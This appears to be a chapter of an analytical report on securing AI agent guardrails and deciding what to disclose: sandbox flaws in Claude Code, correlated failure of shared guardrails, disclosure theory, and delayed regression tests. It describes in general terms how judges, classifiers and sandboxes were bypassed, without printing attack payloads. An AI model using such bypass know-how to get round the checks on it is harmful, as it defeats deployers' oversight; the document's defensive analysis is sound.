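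The security researcher Aonan Guan later found a second flaw, which could let an agent reach addresses that its policy forbade. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team had already found it. The company put the fix in the public library on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in Claude Code on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. Going by those dates, the flaw was in Claude Code for 162 days. For the last four days, anyone could read the fix, but Claude Code users didn't yet have it.

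Guan's main complaint is that Anthropic didn't adequately notify users. It filed the first advisory against the library, whose name most Claude Code users don't know, and didn't warn those users separately. He says a team using the affected configuration had "no way to know the sandbox was effectively off". For the second flaw, Anthropic issued no public vulnerability number and didn't mention the fix in its release notes. Users who updated were protected against future attacks but had no reason to check whether someone had already exploited the flaw.

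Other Anthropic advisories show a more conventional process:

| Tool | Possible result of the flaw | Found by | How users got the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sandbox | Code runs outside the sandbox | Outside researcher | Automatic for most users |
| Memory tool in the Python toolkit | Agent's files no longer confined to their folder | Outside researcher | Users had to update |

GitLab's advisory database credits both researchers, who reported through HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports. GitHub's *Claude SDK for TypeScript* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the memory tool for another programming language and rates it medium severity. As with older software, a longer list of published flaws doesn't necessarily mean a product is less secure.

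Outsiders found at least three of these five flaws, which gives some support to the case for outside review, though researchers also found problems in Claude Code, which is closed. A vendor that knows its customers can notify all of them about a flaw, while the maintainer of a free package usually has no list of users.

Deployers can catch some of these failures without waiting for notice. After every update, the manufacturer's engineer could have the sandboxed agent try to contact a harmless address that the policy forbids. If the connection succeeds, the sandbox isn't working. This test would have revealed the first network flaw on the first day. It probably wouldn't have revealed the second, which normal connections didn't trigger, so the manufacturer would also want a separate firewall that enforces the same limit.

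### Fifty deployers and one miss

A guardrail that works equally well for every deployer can still create a shared risk. Suppose fifty companies face the same new attack, and any guardrail has a 10% chance of missing it. If they all run the same guardrail with the same defaults, there is a 10% chance that all fifty are breached, and otherwise none is. If their guardrails are independent, a few of the companies will usually be breached.

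On average there are 50 × 0.1 = 5 breaches in both cases, but the outcomes are very different:

| Arrangement | Average breaches | Chance of none | Chance of more than ten | Chance of all fifty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guardrail for all | 5 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Five guardrails, each used by ten companies | 5 | 59% | 8% | 0.001% |
| Fifty independent guardrails | 5 | 0.5% | 1% | Practically zero |

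Each company has a 10% chance of a breach under either arrangement, so it has little reason of its own to choose an unusual guardrail. The difference matters to anyone who must handle all the breaches, such as an insurer or a bank that all fifty companies use. If specialists can help only ten companies at once, a shared guardrail creates a 10% chance that forty companies will be left waiting, which is an average of four. With independent guardrails, the average is about 0.01.

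The averages are equal only if attackers don't choose targets by their guardrail, and a real attacker might. Suppose finding an attack that a guardrail misses takes 100 hours. If fifty companies share the guardrail, the attacker spends two hours per victim, compared with 100 hours each if their guardrails are independent. Sharing can therefore make an attack profitable when it wouldn't be worth attempting against one company.

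However, fifty companies writing their own guardrails would probably do a worse job than the maintainers of a shared tool. If those maintainers built a tool that missed only 2% of attacks, the average would fall from five breaches to one, and a single fix would protect everyone. The fifty separate tools might also not be very independent, since many would use the same few language models as judges. A shared guardrail may well be the better choice for a small company, as long as something else limits the damage when it fails.

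Closed products create the same problem and can spread an honest mistake even faster. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's closed security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

The usual remedy is to add layers that fail for different reasons. If a static rule and a judge each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second layer may add almost nothing. It is better to back up a judge with a sandbox or a payment limit at the bank than with a second judge, because sandboxes and payment limits don't have to recognise the attack.

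Each security tool a deployer adds is another program that someone could compromise. If every tool has a 1% chance each year of publishing a malicious release, a deployer with three tools has about a 3% chance each year of receiving one. Adding tools makes a missed attack less likely because all of them have to miss it, but one malicious tool may be enough to steal the company's credentials. The tools therefore need separate permissions, and one that protects against very little may not be worth installing.

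### Old copies and misplaced confidence

A deployer who changes an open tool often ends up maintaining a fork, which doesn't receive the original's fixes automatically. Most forks of the Agent Governance Toolkit are probably personal copies that don't protect any system, but somebody has to merge every security fix into the ones companies run. Attackers can look for forks that lack a published fix.

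Aqua's delayed copy of Trivy was safer than the original only because Aqua had people reviewing the changes. A neglected fork also lags behind the original, but nobody reviews the changes. If the engineer who customised the manufacturer's proxy leaves, the company may keep using her version for years because it still seems to work. Keeping local changes in the policy and configuration files, where the tool allows it, avoids much of this problem. Vendors of closed-source products also copy open-source components into them, and their customers may have no way to tell which version is inside.

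Published tools can also give deployers more confidence than their developers intended. NVIDIA presents its agent framework NOOA as a way to write an agent as ordinary Python code, which engineers can review, test and trace. This makes the agent easier to inspect, but doesn't necessarily restrict what it can do. In its advice on securing agents, NVIDIA warns that prompts, model safeguards and the logic of the software around a model influence what an agent is likely to do but don't strictly limit what it can do. NOOA's checks are part of that surrounding software, so a deployer who treats them as a sandbox is overestimating the protection they provide.

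Deployers may take bigger risks because they have installed a guardrail. Suppose the manufacturer's proxy stops nine out of ten fraudulent payments, so the manufacturer raises the limit for unapproved payments from 5,000 to 50,000 euros. If fraudsters ask for the maximum, the manufacturer's expected loss is the same as before it installed the proxy.

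## Which parts should be published, and which held back?

A maintainer can decide separately whether to publish a guardrail's code, rules, prompts, logs and tests. For a self-hosted proxy like CrabTrap, it makes sense to publish what every deployer has to download and to keep private what belongs to one deployer. The maintainer can hold back the details of a flaw until most deployers have the fix. Regression tests, which check that an old failure hasn't come back, are the hardest case because a test that helps deployers can also describe an attack.

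### How much do attackers learn from trying?

Soldiers hide their defences, while programmers often say that hiding a design adds no security. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) tried to explain why both can be right. Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security in the Clinton administration, compared a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first intruder, but anyone who gets past it knows where it is and can tell others.

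In his model, secrecy works best when attackers can't attack often, learn little from each attempt and don't share what they learn. Firewalls and popular software meet none of these conditions. An attacker can probe them thousands of times with almost no effort, see what works and post it online. Openness helps only if it leads someone to improve the defence.

Swire's published version of 2004 sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. The four combinations are:

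| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrecy | Information sharing within a trusted group |

Different parts of a guardrail belong in different cells. A fraudster gets few attempts at the manufacturer's payments agent, so secrecy has some value there. But publishing the judge's prompt lets the fraudster practise on a copy, which turns what Swire calls a first-time attack into a repeated one.

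Swire also distinguished walls from hidden cameras. An intruder notices a wall but may never learn that a camera was there, so Swire thought firewalls could be open while intrusion detection stayed confidential. A guardrail can act as a wall or a camera. When a static rule blocks a payment, the agent finds out, and the attacker might too. A rule that holds the payment in a queue and quietly alerts an accountant reveals much less, so the manufacturer has more reason to keep it private.

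The model's weak point is its estimate of how much attackers learn. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) warned that defenders who underestimate this will rely on a secret for too long, and Swire agreed in a comment that it is often hard to estimate. In UK AISI's attack on closed classifiers, for example, an automated method extracted enough information from simple verdicts to defeat systems that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks.

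Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that Swire's 2004 article treated disclosure as revealing every detail, which supporters of disclosure don't recommend. Swire's model is more useful when a maintainer applies it to one part of a tool at a time.

### Would attackers find out anyway?

In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full weights of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Critics responded with arguments from software security, for example that attackers would build their own version and that defenders needed to study the threat. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether those arguments hold for AI research.

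On the attackers' side, they ask:

- Would attackers get the knowledge without the publication, by working it out themselves or hearing it from one another?
- Can they understand it, and is it enough to act on?
- Can they turn knowledge about a defence into a better attack?

The questions about defenders are whether they already had the knowledge, how many more people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it will spread. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because a developer can usually write a complete fix within weeks and send it to everyone. AI misuse is often harder to fix because it exploits habits that people can't easily change. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and a software update can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

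Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They mainly considered research that people could misuse directly, such as text generators, whereas the main users of guardrails are defenders. They also left out benefits unrelated to security. For these reasons, their conclusion doesn't apply to guardrails, although the questions they asked still do.

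The most important question here is whether attackers can turn a defence into an attack. Grover, a model from the University of Washington, could both write fake news and detect it. When its developers removed the articles that the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect until the developers trained the detector on many of those too. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. In later tests, Google's closed Model Armor did no better than open detectors against adaptive attackers, which weakens that reason a little.

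The questions about solutions have different answers for two kinds of guardrail failure. A good fix removes a coding flaw in the proxy, as it would any other software flaw. A judge's misjudgement is harder to fix, much like the trusted voice, because the judge has to keep approving honest invoices that resemble fraudulent ones. Reports of misjudgements therefore need more caution than reports of coding flaws, even when both concern the same tool.

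Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that a publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it themselves. Who falls in this "Goldilocks zone", as they call it, depends on what someone publishes. Finished code helps people who couldn't have written it, so a maintainer can avoid giving unskilled attackers a ready-made tool by describing a weakness only in general terms. That description may still be enough for experts who hadn't thought of the weakness themselves.

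Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask which publication decision they would want the whole field to make. Maintainers may be tempted to argue that someone else will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject that excuse because everyone in a field could use it.

### Whom does a delay hold back?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models some of these questions mathematically. Its results are about releasing AI model weights, not guardrails, but part of the reasoning also applies to fixes and tests.

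If a company withholds a capable model, well-resourced attackers will eventually get an equivalent through theft, their own work or another company's release, and so will defenders. In Commey's illustrative baseline, attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. With the random waiting times he assumes, 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after one year. Releasing the model then would give new access to a larger share of defenders (50%) than of attackers (39%).

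Release may still be the wrong choice, because less capable criminals may have no other way to get such a model and would gain almost everything from its release. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each is best for some values of the inputs. Across 2,048 combinations, controlled access was best in 7.7% with narrow input ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. He chose the ranges himself, and nobody has measured the true values, so these percentages are weak evidence of which policy is best in practice.

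The most useful result for a maintainer is a formula for giving defenders a head start. Let *μ* be the rate at which defenders put their protection in place, *λ* the rate at which attackers find the information independently, and *τ* the length of the head start. The chance that a defender is protected before attackers have the information is:

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year head start works only 11% of the time, and a longer one would hardly help. Reducing the time defenders need would help more.

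### What other projects hold back

The easiest arrangement is to publish the engine and keep the rules private. The chat service Discord built Osprey, a program that applies rules to users' activity to catch spam and abuse, and the non-profit ROOST now develops it as open source. Each platform writes its own rules, so platforms can improve the engine together without revealing those rules to spammers. Similarly, Amazon's Cedar, which NVIDIA lists among the alliance's tools, is a public language for writing permissions that each company can keep private. The disadvantage is that a good private rule helps only the company that wrote it.

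Uber went further and, according to NVIDIA's list, released "key components" of the detection software it uses to monitor more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. A company can therefore share software it relies on without publishing the whole system.

Other projects delay publishing their rules. Cisco, for example, makes Snort users who don't pay wait 30 days. The delay may have more to do with income than with security. Swire later treated these two motives as largely independent reasons for secrecy, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. As a security measure, Snort's delay has the problem that Commey describes, because a well-funded attacker can buy a subscription while a small charity waits a month.

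Coordinated disclosure delays the release of information about a flaw, rather than the release of a defence. In 2001, security experts told Swire that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers followed a script and couldn't continue if one step failed, so a company often had time to prepare a fix before announcing the problem. Companies probably have less time now, because a language model can help an unskilled attacker repair the failed step.

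A maintainer can also share details with a closed group. Through its Active Protections Program, Microsoft tells security companies about flaws shortly before it releases the fixes, so their products can detect attacks straight away. In 2012, Microsoft expelled the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech for leaking confidential information. After hackers attacked SharePoint servers in 2025, Microsoft investigated whether another leak had helped them. It then stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, and sent them written descriptions instead.

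Larger groups protect more people but are worse at keeping secrets. If each of 100 members has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. Given that risk, Microsoft's response makes sense because a written description does less damage than working code if it leaks. A small open-source project would also struggle to check its members as Microsoft does.

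Researchers who defeat a guardrail also have to decide what to publish. UK AISI notified the affected companies before publishing its work on closed classifiers and left some details out of the paper. Readers could still learn that checking each request separately was not enough, the finding other defenders most need.

Researchers don't always take such care. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks for research. Researchers acknowledged in 57% of the papers that others could misuse their work, but described a concrete measure to reduce that risk in only 15%. They released the code in 39% and withheld or restricted it for security reasons in 7%. Nine papers involved bypassing a model's safeguards, and none mentioned reporting the bypass to the model's provider.

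Some researchers may have reported a bypass without mentioning it in their papers, which were about attacking computer systems rather than testing guardrails. Even so, the maintainer of an agent guardrail can't assume that everyone who finds a bypass will report it. Conferences may help change this. Happe and Cito found that six major security conferences reserved the right in 2026 to reject papers that didn't meet their ethics requirements. One of them, USENIX Security, requires researchers to describe how they reduced the risks or list the risks that remain.

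### Sharing an incident without publishing it

The alliance's draft SAFE guidelines are meant to provide a middle course between secrecy and publication. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a system in which organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. Analysts would notify the organisations affected and look for safeguards that keep failing. Where appropriate, SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules, machine-readable policies and recommended configurations.

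The proposal cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others and publishes the lessons without naming who reported them. Aviation authorities also waive some penalties for people who report their own mistakes. SAFE would operate within existing legal and contractual duties, so a deployer that reports a data leak to SAFE might still face a fine or a lawsuit. That may discourage deployers from reporting the most serious incidents.

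SAFE would cover both open and closed systems, and SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) notes that organisations could also report agents that misbehave when no attacker is involved. The payments agent's false blocks might not count as security incidents, so deployers would still need to report them to the maintainer. For flaws in critical open-source software, the Linux Foundation has a separate project, Akrites, which coordinates repairs and disclosure. Techzine lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its backers, so a channel that includes all three already exists outside the alliance.

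Sharing reports might also discourage attacks. eWeek's *How Sharing Thwarts Hacks* describes a paper by Michael Smith and Stuart Schechter, who also worked on the OpenBSD study. They argue that someone who has spent time or money finding a flaw in popular software will avoid companies known to share attack data, because one report could make the attack fail everywhere else. This works only if attackers know which companies share. A company could announce that it takes part in SAFE while keeping its reports confidential.

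Deployers also need to know that a flaw exists, though not necessarily how to exploit it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public "system card" for each AI system, stating its intended use, test results and known limits. Each safety flaw that the developer fixes would also get an identifier, like those already used for software vulnerabilities. A maintainer could then publish the affected versions and the likely harm under that identifier while keeping the working attack private. Anthropic issued no public identifier for the second flaw in its sandbox, which is one reason its users had little chance of hearing about it.

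### Choosing part by part

The table applies these ideas to a self-hosted proxy like CrabTrap. The choices are judgements, and a company that hosts its own guardrail could reasonably choose differently.

| Part | Gain from publishing | Gain to an attacker | Reasoned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement code | Outsiders can find coding flaws and check what the proxy does | A faster search for the same flaws | Publish |
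| Default rules | Users can correct false blocks and fill gaps | A way to find gaps in advance | Publish, and let deployers add private rules |
| Shared judge prompt | Others can test and improve it | A copy to practise on | Publish |
| Deployer's policy | A template for similar companies | The limits of one company's agent | Keep private, and publish an invented example |
| Thresholds | Sensible starting values | Knowledge of what escapes extra checks | Publish the defaults, but keep each deployer's values private |
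| Logs | Real edge cases | Confidential data and a record of what worked | Keep private, and share cleaned examples and error counts |
| Unfixed bypass reports | A warning, and more people looking for a fix | A working attack | Tell the maintainer privately and agree a deadline |
| Regression tests | A way for deployers to check their own installations | A possible attack on those who haven't updated | Publish tests for false blocks at once and most others after a delay |

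If deployers run the judge themselves, its prompt can't be kept secret, because every deployer needs a copy and an attacker can download the tool as easily as the manufacturer can. Swire made a similar point about fixes for popular software, which a company can't send to thousands of administrators without attackers getting them too. To keep the prompt secret, the maintainer would have to run the judge on its own servers, and deployers would have to send the maintainer their agents' requests, including the confidential ones.

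A deployer can keep its thresholds private because nobody outside the company needs them. If fraudsters know that payments under 5,000 euros need no approval, they will ask for 4,900. Even if the manufacturer keeps the figure private, employees and suppliers may guess it, so it would be safer to have an accountant also check a random tenth of the smaller payments. Fraudsters could know about these checks and still not know which payments to avoid. If they sent ten invoices, the chance that all ten would escape a check is about 35%. Swire also recommended randomness, because attackers can't use what they learned yesterday if the defence has changed today.

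Publishing logs can help attackers even with names and passwords removed. An attacker could send a company a distinctive request, find it in the published logs and learn how that company's guardrail responded. Sharing totals, such as how often people overruled each rule, is safer.

Deployers may be able to protect themselves from a bypass before the maintainer fixes it. Without describing the attack, the maintainer can warn them that the judge is unreliable for a certain type of payment and advise them to require human approval for those payments. If criminals are already using the bypass, secrecy protects much less, and a more detailed warning may be worth the risk. A deadline for publishing the report is useful because a maintainer who can keep it private indefinitely has less reason to fix the bypass quickly.

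### When the test describes the attack

Suppose someone finds a request that makes the proxy approve a fraudulent payment, and the maintainer fixes the problem. A good engineer would turn the request into a regression test, which is the kind of work Microsoft designed RAMPART for. If the test is public, every deployer can run it, including those who have modified the proxy and need to check that the fix still works. But attackers can also use the test against deployers who haven't updated.

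Some regression tests avoid this problem. A test for a false block contains a legitimate request, such as a payment that includes a sixteen-digit order number, so the maintainer can usually publish it immediately. Tests for some coding flaws can check the result without showing the attack method, for example by trying to contact a forbidden address from inside the sandbox.

When the test has to contain the attack, the maintainer can release the fix first and the test later. Firefox's developers do this for serious security bugs. The delay has limited value because attackers can also study the fix. Commey's formula gives a rough idea of how much it helps. The table uses invented times and shows the chance that a deployer updates before attackers learn of the bypass, either from the fix or from the test:

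| Average time to update | Average time to learn the bypass from the fix | Test held back for 30 days | Test held back for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 60 days | 65% | 75% |
| 20 days | 5 days | 20% | 20% |
| 2 days | 60 days | 97% | 97% |
| 2 days | 5 days | 71% | 71% |

If the maintainer published the test together with the fix, the chance would be zero in this model, because no deployer updates instantly. Holding the test back for a month therefore helps in every row. Extending the delay to 90 days helps only in the first row, where deployers and attackers are both slow. Faster updates help much more. Mythos Preview once needed only half a day to turn a known Linux flaw into a working attack, so the maintainer should expect skilled attackers to be quick. The delay still protects deployers from attackers who could copy a test but couldn't work out the bypass from the fix.

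Holding back the test makes it harder for honest deployers to check the fix. The manufacturer's engineer may have merged the fix into her own version of the proxy and have no way to tell whether it works. The maintainer could send her the test privately, but would have to decide whom to trust, as Microsoft does with MAPP. A delay of about a month seems reasonable for a coding flaw, as long as the maintainer announces the fix clearly and most deployers update within that time.

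A test for a judge's mistake may stay dangerous for longer, because the fix is often incomplete. After Apollo's attacks led Anthropic to improve auto mode, the new version still missed about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed. Publishing one successful attack on a judge could help someone find another that works even against deployers who have updated. Before publishing an attack, the maintainer should test many variations of it. If a substantial share still succeed, it would be better to publish the type of failure and the judge's error rate than the attack.

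Keeping some of these tests private permanently would also make the measurements more accurate, because developers can adjust the judge to pass a public test without making it much better at recognising similar attacks. Deployers would then have to trust whoever runs the private tests, though. A neutral group such as SAFE could test each new version and publish only the scores. It would have to guard the tests closely, since anyone who stole them could try the attacks on every deployer of the tool.
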